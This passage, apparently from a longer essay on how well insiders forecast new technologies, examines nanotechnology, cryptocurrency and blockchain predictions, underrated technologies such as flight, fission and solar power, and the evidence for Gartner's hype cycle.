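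Estimates of the field's size also depend on whether they include older technologies. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) cites a Lux estimate of $158 billion for 2004, of which $146 billion came from "established" nanotechnologies, such as metal alloys, microchips, and zeolites (porous minerals). Manufacturers had been making these for decades. Leaving them out reduces the estimate to about $12 billion, a thirteenth of the original figure.

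### What arrived

The second programme's science has produced important products. In the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, tiny fatty spheres called lipid nanoparticles protect the genetic material and carry it into cells. Quantum dots, semiconductor crystals so small that their size determines their colour, improve the picture in many televisions. In 2015 Time reported that Intel was making processors with 1.3 billion 14-nanometre transistors each.

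How much credit the Initiative deserves is less clear. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before 2000 and had strong commercial reasons to continue. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) also highlights the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went to three scientists for metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal ions and organic molecules. Chemists discovered the first frameworks in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the Initiative began, though American agencies later funded one of the winners.

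The Council puts the Initiative's total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion requested for 2026, which was about a third less than agencies had spent in 2024. The total is loosely defined because it adds up whatever each agency classifies as nanotechnology. NASA's figures, for example, now include work by its science directorate that it did not previously report. The Council's chart of annual funding also excludes almost $5 billion of supplementary spending between 2020 and 2022 by BARDA, the agency that buys and develops medical defences against emergencies.

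The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025) puts the combined revenue of private nanotechnology companies from 2002 to 2022 at nearly $1 trillion, an average of less than $50 billion a year. Lux had counted $318 billion of American revenue in 2013 alone. The Academies also say that the United States is still in the early stages of reaping returns on its investment.

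In 2003 Roco made one forecast that avoids the problem of labels. He noted that information technology had added more than one percentage point a year to American productivity growth in the 1990s, and he expected nanotechnology to have a similar or larger effect once it reached a critical mass. American productivity growth slowed after about 2005. Roco gave no date, and other factors could have hidden the benefit, but an effect of that size before 2015 seems unlikely.

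By late 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone a desktop factory that could copy itself, and the two decades in Kurzweil's forecast were nearly over. This counts against anyone who expected assemblers soon. It is weaker evidence that they are impossible, because governments never funded the coordinated engineering project that Drexler said assemblers would require. He blamed the lack of funding on the "dangerous illusion" that the goal was infeasible. But dozens of countries started nanotechnology programmes, and at least one would probably have pursued assemblers seriously if early experiments had made them look achievable.

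Critics could not test a nanofactory within weeks, the way they had tested cold fusion, because building one would first require a long series of inventions. Drexler's forecast has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted in forty years.

### Success without the label

Little resembling the predicted nanotechnology industry is visible today, partly because of how the technology spread. Harper argues in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that "a scale of measurement is not a market segment". Companies sometimes sold products as nanotechnology, but more often an established industry used it to improve something it already made, which customers still called a vaccine or a television. A technology that spreads this way could seem to have disappeared even if it were very successful.

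Historians who count failed booms are likely to make this mistake because they remember a technology by the name its promoters gave it. Nuclear power is easier to judge because reactors remain recognisable and their output can be measured in a standard unit. Nanotechnology has neither advantage, so a list of failed predictions that includes it without comment probably exaggerates how badly insiders did.

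A loose definition can also make a technology look more successful than it was. Once people define nanotechnology by size, its supporters can claim almost any advance in chemistry, medicine or electronics, including many that would have happened anyway. The Council now calls nanotechnology a foundation of artificial intelligence because AI runs on chips with nanoscale parts. By that reasoning, the forecast of a new industrial revolution would almost certainly count as correct as long as some industry that uses small structures did well.

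A fairer test would compare each product with what engineers would have made without the research labeled nanotechnology. Lux's 11% premium was a crude attempt to do this for prices. A vaccine would need a different measure, such as how much later it would have arrived without lipid nanoparticles. Analysts would still have to divide the credit between nanotechnology and the older study of fats and cell membranes.

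## Cryptocurrency and blockchain: forecasts since 2008

Cryptocurrency is easier to date and measure than nanotechnology. It began with a single paper in 2008, and anyone can look up its price. But the price only shows what people will pay for a token, and many buy because they expect to sell it for more later, whatever they think of the technology.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with nobody in charge. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed using one to run electronic cash. Digital money is easy to copy, so a seller needs to know that the buyer has not already spent the same coin. Banks solve this by keeping the accounts. In Nakamoto's design, users announce every payment to the whole network, and computers gather the payments into blocks. To add a block, a computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error,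 which earns its owner new coins. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone altering an old payment must redo that block and every later one faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

Nakamoto calculated how long a seller should wait before trusting a payment. Waiting for five more blocks reduces the risk that an attacker with 10% of the network's computing power can reverse the payment to less than 0.1%. If the attacker has 30%, the seller has to wait for 24 blocks, or about four hours at ten minutes a block.

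The Bitcoin paper made modest claims. Nakamoto wanted online payments that didn't depend on a bank, and the email announcing the paper described a system "with no trusted third party" (Nakamoto, 2008, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*). In the paper, Nakamoto did not predict the end of state money or the value of a coin. The network has run since January 2009, so Nakamoto was right on the narrow question of whether the technology works.

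### Three different forecasts

Later supporters were more ambitious, but their predictions differed. Some expected cryptocurrency to replace the money that governments issue. Others, including many large companies, expected blockchains to become general infrastructure for records and trade, with or without a currency. Many investors just expected token prices to rise. Any of these predictions could come true without the others. For example, a bank can use a blockchain that has no token, and a token can rise in price even if hardly anyone spends it.

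The forecast that cryptocurrency would replace state money has done worst. Deloitte's page *Blockchain* described early adopters who "passionately claim" that the technology will remove dependence on banks and governments. The clearest test came in El Salvador, which made bitcoin legal tender alongside the US dollar in September 2021. Few people used it for everyday payments, and in January 2025, after agreeing a loan with the International Monetary Fund, the country stopped requiring businesses to accept it. No large economy has replaced its currency with a cryptocurrency. However, most people who made this forecast gave no date, so they can still argue that it needs more time.

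### The World Economic Forum's survey

One forecast about infrastructure did have a date and a number. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a March 2015 survey in which the Forum asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when 21 "tipping points" would occur. It received 816 responses. One tipping point was 10% of world GDP being "stored on blockchain technology".

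Of the respondents, 57.9% expected this by 2025, about 22% expected it later, and 20.4% said it would never happen. The Forum gave an average date of 2027, but it left out everyone who answered "never". With them included, the median answer was 2025 at the latest, because more than half of all respondents chose 2025 or earlier.

World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the 10% target is about $12 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026) puts the value of all cryptocurrencies on 6 December 2026 at $1.71 trillion, about a seventh of the target. The record, set in October 2025, was a little over $4 trillion, about a third of the target. To reach the target by the average date of 2027, the December 2026 total would have to grow sevenfold in about a year.

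This comparison is rough, mainly because the question was badly defined. GDP is what the world produces in a year, not a stock of wealth that can be stored. The Forum compared GDP with the market value of bitcoin, so the market value of all cryptocurrencies is the natural test. But market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, including coins whose owners have lost the keys, and holders could never sell them all at that price. Market value also omits what companies record on private blockchains without issuing a token. Including those records would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

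The Forum also seems to have overstated the starting point. It put the total worth of bitcoin at around $20 billion, but in March 2015 about 14 million coins were trading at less than $300 each, for a total of roughly $4 billion. Reaching 10% of world output, then about $8 trillion, would have required 400-fold growth from the Forum's figure, or 2,000-fold from the lower one. Bitcoin alone is now worth more than $900 billion, over 200 times its value in 2015, so the respondents were right to expect enormous growth but overestimated how much there would be.

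Their other answers help explain why. The table shows four of the tipping points, none of which had occurred by the end of 2025.

| Predicted for 2025 | Respondents who expected it |
|---|---|
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% |
| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | 81.1% |
| Driverless cars equal to 10% of all cars on US roads | 78.2% |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% |

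Respondents to the Forum's survey were more doubtful about blockchains than about any of the other 20 tipping points except the appointment of an AI to a company's board of directors. Most worked in information technology generally, and presumably few had much money in bitcoin, so a wish to raise its price can hardly explain their answers. They appear to have overestimated how fast almost every new technology would spread. Their answers are better evidence of sincere optimism than anything a token seller said in public, but the Forum surveyed no outsiders, who may have been just as hopeful.

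### Projects that companies abandoned

Interest in blockchains as infrastructure grew after the 2015 survey. The World Economic Forum's *Blockchain* (2017) announced a white paper according to which the technology could soon create an internet era "even more disruptive and transformative than the current one". Deloitte cited the survey on its page and correctly reported that a majority expected the 10% threshold by 2025, but did not mention that a fifth had answered "never". PwC advertised a report that put the potential gain to world GDP at $1.76 trillion over a decade. That is about 1.5% of the world's current annual output, which is useful but small for a technology expected to replace the current internet. Consultancies also sell advice on adopting blockchains, so they benefit when clients believe such numbers.

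In one of the largest attempts, the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) announced in December 2017 that it would replace its system for settling share trades with one based on blockchain. It had also bought a stake in the supplier, Digital Asset. After several postponements and a critical outside review, ASX halted the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. A year later it chose a conventional replacement.

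In 2018 IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a blockchain platform on which shippers, ports and customs offices could share documents. Several of Maersk's main competitors joined, but in November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close it, saying that the industry had not cooperated widely enough to make it commercially viable. They did not publish the platform's cost.

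Facebook's digital currency failed for more political reasons. In June 2019 the company announced the currency, Libra, which it planned to run with a group of other companies. Governments and central banks objected, several large payment companies withdrew, and in January 2022 the group sold the project's technology for about $200 million.

Three famous failures are not enough to show how often blockchain projects fail, and large computer projects of every kind are often late or abandoned. But these failures do suggest what the forecasters overlooked. Nakamoto's design is slower and more wasteful than an ordinary database, but strangers can use it without trusting anyone. ASX had less to gain from the technology because investors already trusted it to settle their trades. Maersk's competitors still had to rely on a platform that Maersk partly owned, and a shared record could not remove their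 worry about that.

### Booms and crashes

Price forecasts have been more accurate. The table gives bitcoin's approximate price at each major peak and at the following low.

| Peak | Price | Later low | Price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | $1,150 | January 2015 | $170 | 85% |
| December 2017 | $19,700 | December 2018 | $3,200 | 84% |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | November 2022 | $15,500 | 78% |
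| October 2025 | $126,000 | December 2026 (so far) | $40,900 | 68% |

The last low comes from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). By 6 December the price had recovered to $46,506. Each peak and each low has been higher than the one before, so people who bought early and held have made very large gains. Someone who bought at the peak in November 2021 had lost about a third of their money five years later.

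Insiders and outsiders have both made bad predictions about bitcoin's price. In 2014 the venture capitalist Tim Draper, who had just bought nearly 30,000 bitcoins at a government auction, predicted that the price would reach $10,000 within three years. It reached that price about two months late. In 2018 he predicted $250,000 by 2022, but the price ended that year below $17,000. The economist Kenneth Rogoff said in 2018 that in ten years a price of $100 was more likely than $100,000. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024. The ten years are not over, but even after the latest crash the price is nearly half of $100,000 and more than 400 times $100.

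The hype-cycle model has one peak and one trough, whereas Bitcoin has had four of each. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, suggest a possible mechanism for repeated booms. They distinguish emotional expectations, which people adopt and abandon quickly, from logical ones, which spread slowly because people need specific knowledge to form them. While little is known about a new technology, people can attach almost any meaning to it. They write that the different meanings of Bitcoin, such as a substitute for state money or a store of value, have generated "multiple rounds of excitement and disappointment". Supporters disappointed by one meaning could move on to another.

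Shi and Herniman mention Bitcoin only as an illustration. They did not measure expectations about it, and their only data came from interviews about impact investing, which channels money towards social problems. Their theory implies that logical expectations gradually displace emotional ones, so one might expect later booms to be weaker. Bitcoin's peaks loosely fit this pattern. The 2017 peak was 17 times the 2013 peak, the 2021 peak was 3.5 times the 2017 peak, and the 2025 peak was only 1.8 times the 2021 peak. But a large market needs much more new money to double than a small one, and that alone may explain why the multiples shrank.

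After a crash, supporters often cite the hype cycle as a reason to expect recovery. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, objects that during the trough they have no evidence that the technology will recover, and that most new technologies fail. His logic is sound, since few technologies follow the curve. He was writing after the 2018 crash, however, and the price later rose to many times its previous peak. But Gerard's main complaint was that blockchains had shown no practical use after ten years, and a higher price is not evidence of practical use.

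### The defenders' case

Stablecoins are a better answer. Their issuers promise to keep each token at a fixed value, nearly always one US dollar, by holding reserves such as short-term government debt. By late 2025, stablecoins worth about $300 billion were in circulation. Traders use them to move between cryptocurrencies, and people in countries with high inflation, such as Argentina and Turkey, use them to save in dollars without an American bank account. This is a considerable benefit for someone whose savings would otherwise lose a third of their value in a year.

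Governments have also become more accepting. The European Union's rules for cryptocurrencies took full effect in December 2024. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, its first federal law on stablecoins, which requires issuers to back every token with safe assets. Libra's backers had wanted to issue a similar token six years earlier, so their idea may have been merely premature.

Large financial institutions now take part too. Since January 2024, Americans have been able to use ordinary brokerage accounts to buy funds that hold bitcoin, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, runs the biggest of them. Investors can leave these funds as easily, and they withdrew a net $715.6 million on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Market Value Falls to $1.002 Trillion in No. 19 Global Ranking* (2026). BlackRock also offers a fund of government debt whose shares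 are tokens on a blockchain. In 2025 it held more than $2 billion of the more than $13 trillion BlackRock managed.

These developments support the forecast about infrastructure much more than the one about state money. A stablecoin owner has to trust the issuer, the issuer's bank and the US government, which is nearly the opposite of what Nakamoto proposed. Stablecoins probably strengthen the dollar, the most powerful state currency, by making it easier to obtain abroad.

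Stablecoins are also still small. On 6 December 2026, all tokens other than bitcoin and ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, were worth about $600 billion, so stablecoins were worth at most that much. American bank deposits alone total about $18 trillion. Cryptocurrency has clearly not failed as cold fusion did, but it would be hard to rank it above credit cards, which are at level 7 on Silver's scale of historical importance.

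### Forecasts from people who own the asset

Cryptocurrency differs from the earlier cases because the people who promote it usually own some. Goodman and Krymm would not have become richer if readers believed their prediction of 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The price of a token depends largely on how many people want it, so an owner who persuades the public that it will change the world can profit at once and sell long before anyone can check the forecast.

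During the crash of December 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) reported that investors were selling after authorities and technology companies warned that encryption needed to improve. Bitcoin relies on digital signatures to prove who owns each coin, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private keys behind them. Investors feared that advances in AI might also weaken this protection. Crypto executives played down the immediate danger. They understand the system better than most of the sellers and may well be right, but they would have had a strong reason to say the same thing if they were privately alarmed. Zcash, a rival cryptocurrency said to be developing protection against quantum computers, rose by around 30% in a day, and its owners had an equally strong reason to emphasise the threat.

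Owning a token is only limited evidence that insiders believe their own forecasts, even if they have risked their own money. Suppose a token has a 5% chance of rising 100-fold and will otherwise become worthless. Each dollar invested returns five dollars on average, so someone who can afford the loss could sensibly buy some while believing it will probably fail. Founders who received their tokens for almost nothing have risked even less. A high price is similarly ambiguous, since it may reflect a small chance of enormous success or a belief that other buyers will arrive.

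Critics can have interests too. Bankers who dismissed bitcoin in its early years were talking about a possible competitor, and some of their banks now sell it to clients. Public statements from either side are therefore weak evidence unless they come with data that outsiders can check, such as how many people use a system and for what.

This makes cryptocurrency a poor test of whether closeness to a technology distorts judgement. An extravagant forecast from a token owner may be a sincere mistake or a sales pitch, and we can't tell which from the words alone. A better test would be to ask token owners, developers who own no tokens and economists the same dated questions in confidence, and pay them for accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. Records of insiders' trades would also help, because a founder who predicts a tenfold rise while steadily selling probably doesn't believe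 the prediction.

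## Counterexamples: flight, atomic energy, solar power and the internet

A list of famous failures cannot show how often insiders promise too much. If insiders had made grand claims for 100 technologies and been right about 60, someone who read only about the 40 failures could not tell whether the true failure rate was 40% or 95%.

A list of technologies that insiders underrated has the same weakness. Luke Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012) originally accused scientists of overconfidence for predicting that certain technologies were more than 50 years away. A reader asked how he could know they were overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. Muehlhauser withdrew the accusation because he did not know how the scientists' other predictions had turned out.

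Underrated technologies can still disprove the claim that insiders always expect too much, and they show how well-informed people come to expect too little. But the quotations need checking. One of the most popular, that everything that can be invented has been invented, is attributed to the head of the US Patent Office in 1899, but there is no good evidence that he said it.

### Flight

The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. In a speech to the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. In Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he adds that he has "refrained from all prediction" ever since, while in Muehlhauser's version he says that he has distrusted himself. Time gives the 1901 forecast as "a thousand years", which sounds more like exasperation than an estimate. The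 50-year figure comes from Wilbur's own recollection seven years later, when he was accepting a gold medal and his mistake made the achievement sound greater.

Wilbur Wright had reasons to be gloomy in 1901. Hopes for flight had risen after 1885 and then collapsed. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up, a machine funded by the French government failed, and two leading experimenters, Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, died in their gliders. The Wrights' own 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. Someone who took the outside view that year, using the previous fifteen years of attempts as the reference class, would probably have shared Wilbur's pessimism.

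Over the following months the brothers tested model wings in a wind tunnel, and their 1902 glider flew well. They had solved a problem in about a year that Wilbur had thought would take decades. He kept working on it, though, so he may never have fully believed his own forecast.

### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, mentions a warning to anyone who hoped to get power this way: "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Muehlhauser quotes Rutherford as calling atomic energy "a very poor kind of thing", but that phrase is not in the *Nature* report or in the passage from *The Times* reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011).

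The *Times* passage makes the dismissal look narrower. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which his colleagues fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit that the machine used far more energy than it produced. He called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", which was true. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives another version, in which he limited his remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge.

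Rutherford seems to have believed the broader claim as well. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes a biography in which Rutherford says of controlling atomic energy for commercial use, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford's public denials were deliberately misleading, meant to postpone a terrible weapon. Rutherford did say in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy before people had learned to live in peace. But Badash and colleagues quote him reassuring an old friend that, if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He had no obvious reason to mislead a friend, so the remark counts somewhat against Jenkin. The remark was also wrong, because uranium deposits in Gabon had sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago, as scientists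 discovered in 1972.

Other researchers were much more hopeful. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, was convinced that people would eventually harness atomic energy. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy nuclei contained, said in 1922 that releasing and controlling this energy might become the greatest achievement of the human race. He was thinking of hydrogen fusion, which still supplies no commercial power. A historian could make the physicists of the time look blind or visionary by choosing which of them to quote.

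Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. As he crossed Southampton Row, he realised that an element might exist whose nucleus would split when hit by a neutron and emit two more. Those two could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 nuclei would be splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. This would avoid the inefficiency that Rutherford had described, because nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, as they repel protons, and because a chain reaction would supply its own neutrons.

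BBC's *A Point of View* points out that Szilard gave two accounts of how he came to refute Rutherford. In one he had the idea on 12 September, which fits the popular story that he refuted Rutherford within a day. In the other he had it in early October, after weeks of thinking.

Szilard then had to find an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in March 1934 and first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 elements systematically, but could not raise it, and few physicists were interested. After experiments with indium also failed, he gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, asking to withdraw it. Just over two weeks later, on 6 January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence that uranium splits, and Szilard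 cancelled his request on 26 January.

Enrico Fermi, who soon led the work on the first reactor, was also doubtful at first. When Szilard's colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by calling a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", Fermi answered 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the necessary neutrons that March, and Fermi's team ran the reactor in December 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" speech. A single success does not show that the 10% estimate was wrong. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

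### Solar power

Energy costs allow a better test than anecdotes because researchers can compare many numerical forecasts with the outcomes. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) made the first systematic comparison of this kind. In an expert elicitation, a structured survey, specialists give a range of possible values as well as a central estimate. The paper's database contained 25 sets of elicitation data from 2007 to 2016, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

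Researchers compared forecasts with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water. The researchers also calculated what four simple models would have predicted from the data available at earlier dates.

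Some of the models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright, no relation to the Wright brothers, proposed it in 1936. At 20% per doubling, ten doublings reduce cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level. The other models used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best.

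For five of the six energy technologies, the median forecasts of 2019 costs from both experts and models were too high. The experts were therefore too pessimistic about most of these technologies, but professional caution can hardly be the main reason, because the models' forecasts were also too high. Meng and colleagues attribute the errors to policies and market forces that made costs fall faster than before.

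The experts were generally more certain than the models. A forecaster's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and the experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower. This is evidence that the experts were overconfident, though they erred toward pessimism, while the nuclear forecasters had erred toward optimism.

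The comparison covers at most ten years and one sector. The same policies and fall in interest rates affected several of the technologies at once, so five errors in one direction are weaker evidence than five independent errors would be.

Wind power experts made a similar mistake. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compares the results of the lab's 2015 survey with later costs and finds that most experts had not anticipated how fast costs would fall. Onshore wind costs had recently been falling by 35 to 46% with each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the earlier ones.

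The best-known underestimates of solar power are of how much the world would build. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency's main scenario reached 244 gigawatts in 2030, which implied adding about 10.5 gigawatts a year. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, fourteen years early. In 2025 alone it added between 500 and 700 gigawatts, depending on whether one measures the panels' output before or after conversion for the grid. Even the lower figure is nearly 50 times the annual rate in the scenario.

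Later editions repeated the error. They generally projected that annual additions would stay near their latest level, but actual additions kept growing. The agency replies that its scenarios show where existing or announced policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of the 2009 figure, since Germany and China later did much to make solar power cheap, but it is less convincing for a series of misses in the same direction.

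The agency also doesn't count as an insider here, because it neither makes nor sells panels. Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, published a higher scenario at about the same time, with roughly 920 gigawatts in 2030, but even this was too low. The enthusiasts were therefore closer to the truth about solar power than the neutral analysts.

Clean-energy experts have sometimes been too optimistic, however. Gambhir et al. (2021) report that forecasters overestimated how far nuclear costs would fall and underestimated the fall for offshore wind. Forecasts about hydrogen also erred in both directions. At least one of the two kinds of electrolyser was cheaper in 2019 than the median forecast, but the specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in 2022 expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost less than half of what it did in 2024.

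### The internet and the railways

Robert Metcalfe helped invent Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers. In December 1995 he wrote in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University reproduces the passage. Metcalfe gave 11 reasons, including that the network handled overloads badly and that flat-rate pricing could not pay for the new capacity that growth would require.

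In April 1997, Metcalfe ate his column predicting the internet's collapse in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) explained that he had been waiting for a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users would lose a billion hours of access. In the worst outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL, users lost 118 million hours. According to IT World Canada, he later said that he had predicted a devastating outage, not the end of the internet. This softens his original claim, because he had also written in the column that continued growth would be unaffordable "if there were any, but there won't be".

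Metcalfe admitted that he ate the column partly for publicity, and that in 1996 he had been arguing for internet providers to cooperate more closely. People can use forecasts of disaster, like optimistic ones, to promote what they want. Such a forecast may also help prevent the disaster, although nothing suggests that his did.

Four years later, the people who had bet on the internet seemed to be the ones who were wrong. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Over the same period, the number of internet users rose from roughly 400 million to more than 600 million, and it reached about 6 billion in 2025.

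Some insiders still made terrible forecasts. In the late 1990s WorldCom, whose subsidiary carried much of the internet's traffic, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12-fold each year. It was doubling about once a year, and telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone then needed. The people selling the network correctly predicted that it would matter enormously, but they badly overestimated how much capacity customers would buy over the next few years.

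British railway investors had made a similar mistake in the 1840s. Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. But they built about 6,200 miles of the lines authorised from 1844 to 1846, more than half the length of Britain's present network. Both booms show that a technology can have lasting importance even if share prices crash. They cannot show how often this happens, since people remember them partly because the networks survived.

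### Opposite bias or wide error

Muehlhauser withdrew his accusation of overconfidence but still complained of inconsistency. Scientists would agree with him that the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that a particular technology was more than 50 years away. He called the error he suspected "overconfident pessimism." Someone who is 90% sure that an invention will take more than 50 years gives it only a 10% chance in the next half-century, or about 0.2% a year. A forecast that precise requires knowledge, such as a good understanding of the obstacles.

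He suggests that experts concentrate on a difficulty, see no way round it, and mistake their ignorance for evidence that the problem is extremely hard. That fits Wilbur Wright in 1901 well. He also thinks that scientists regard doubt as a virtue, so "it won't happen soon" feels like caution even when it is a bold prediction. A commenter on the essay added that scientists lose less prestige when their pessimism proves wrong than when their enthusiasm does. If so, academic researchers may lean towards pessimism in public for the same sort of reason that founders lean towards optimism.

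Muehlhauser's argument is weaker for inventions that nobody knows to be possible. Most speculative inventions do not arrive in any given half-century, so a person who knows nothing else about one can reasonably give it a low chance. Another commenter pointed out that we can be confidently pessimistic about perpetual motion, because physics rules it out. The physicists who correctly doubted cold fusion in April 1989 had a similar kind of reason.

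Knowing in advance which technologies are predictable would also help. Armstrong and Sotala contrasted problems that need a new insight, such as the Riemann hypothesis, with those that yield to steady effort, or "grind". Fission needed an insight, while solar power improved mostly through grind. That should have made solar power easy to forecast, but forecasts from both the experts and the formulas underestimated its progress.

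These cases are poor evidence that insiders are generally biased towards pessimism. Rutherford's colleagues disagreed with him, Metcalfe was campaigning, and the agency that underestimated solar power was not in the solar business. The evidence is better that people give ranges that are too narrow, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. Muehlhauser cites research finding that ranges people are 80% sure of contain the true value only 30 to 40% of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman raised this to nearly 60% by asking for the low and high ends separately, so that people had to think of reasons for each.

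## Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

The internet and Britain's railways both went through a crash and then became indispensable, which is the path the hype cycle describes. Jackie Fenn drew the curve in 1995 for a single research note, soon after she joined Gartner, and clients kept asking her to update it. Gartner now publishes around 100 of these charts a year, covering about 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019).

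### How Gartner draws the curve

Fenn created the hype cycle by adding together two older curves. One is a bell curve of expectations, which grow with publicity and collapse when early products disappoint. The other is an S-curve of the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

Suppose the burst contributes 80 points in year 2, 5 in year 5 and nothing in year 10, while maturity contributes 2, 15 and 60 in the same years. The totals are a peak of 82, a trough of 20 and a recovery to 60. The trough appears only because the burst fades before the technology matures. If maturity had reached 60 by year 3, there would be no deep trough, and if it had never passed 15, there would be no recovery. The model therefore produces the complete curve only with particular timing, which it does not guarantee.

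The two shapes also have no common unit in which to add them. Expectation is an opinion about the future, whereas maturity concerns performance and adoption. Shi and Herniman point out that most researchers who test the model measure expectations indirectly, by counting patents, news articles or online searches. These counts can easily differ from what people expect. A scandal, for example, increases news coverage of a technology while lowering people's hopes for it.

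Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place a technology on the curve. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained that the analysts rely more on the amount of hype early in the curve and more on maturity later, so what the vertical axis measures in effect changes from left to right. In interviews with researchers, analysts have described long arguments over each position. They consider vendor briefings, conversations with clients, market forecasts, press coverage and Google Trends, but the final decision is a judgement. Dozens of people, and occasionally hundreds, may help produce one chart.

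Two of the analysts' working rules make the charts poor evidence for the model. The analysts try never to move a technology backwards, because that would admit a mistake, so the charts can't normally show a second peak, although two kinds of AI service did move backwards in 2024. On at least some charts, they also remove a technology after three years to make room for new ones, which is too soon to show a full cycle, since Linden and Fenn said one normally took five to eight years. The analysts also have to place every technology somewhere on the curve, so they assume the pattern that a test should look for.

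Linden and Fenn allowed for many exceptions as well.

| Path | What happens | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | People adopt it within two to four years, with no peak or trough | Instant messaging, text messages |
| Phoenix | Enthusiasm and disappointment keep returning | Artificial intelligence, biometrics |
| Ghost | It works, but too few people want it | Interactive television, video on demand |
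| Extinct | A competitor replaces it before it matures | Analogue high-definition television |
| Embedded | It becomes part of other products and loses its separate identity | Push technology, which sends users information unprompted |

Video on demand has since become an ordinary way to watch films, so it was early rather than unwanted. The model allows so many exceptions that almost any history fits it. But Linden and Fenn also made a testable claim, that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment". This claim covers the rise and the fall but not a recovery.

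### Checks against the records

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for the energy and utility industries from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it), they compared the positions Gartner gave them with counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method on the basis of this comparison, and urged the firm to base the curve on a mathematical model so that analysts could measure a technology's position.

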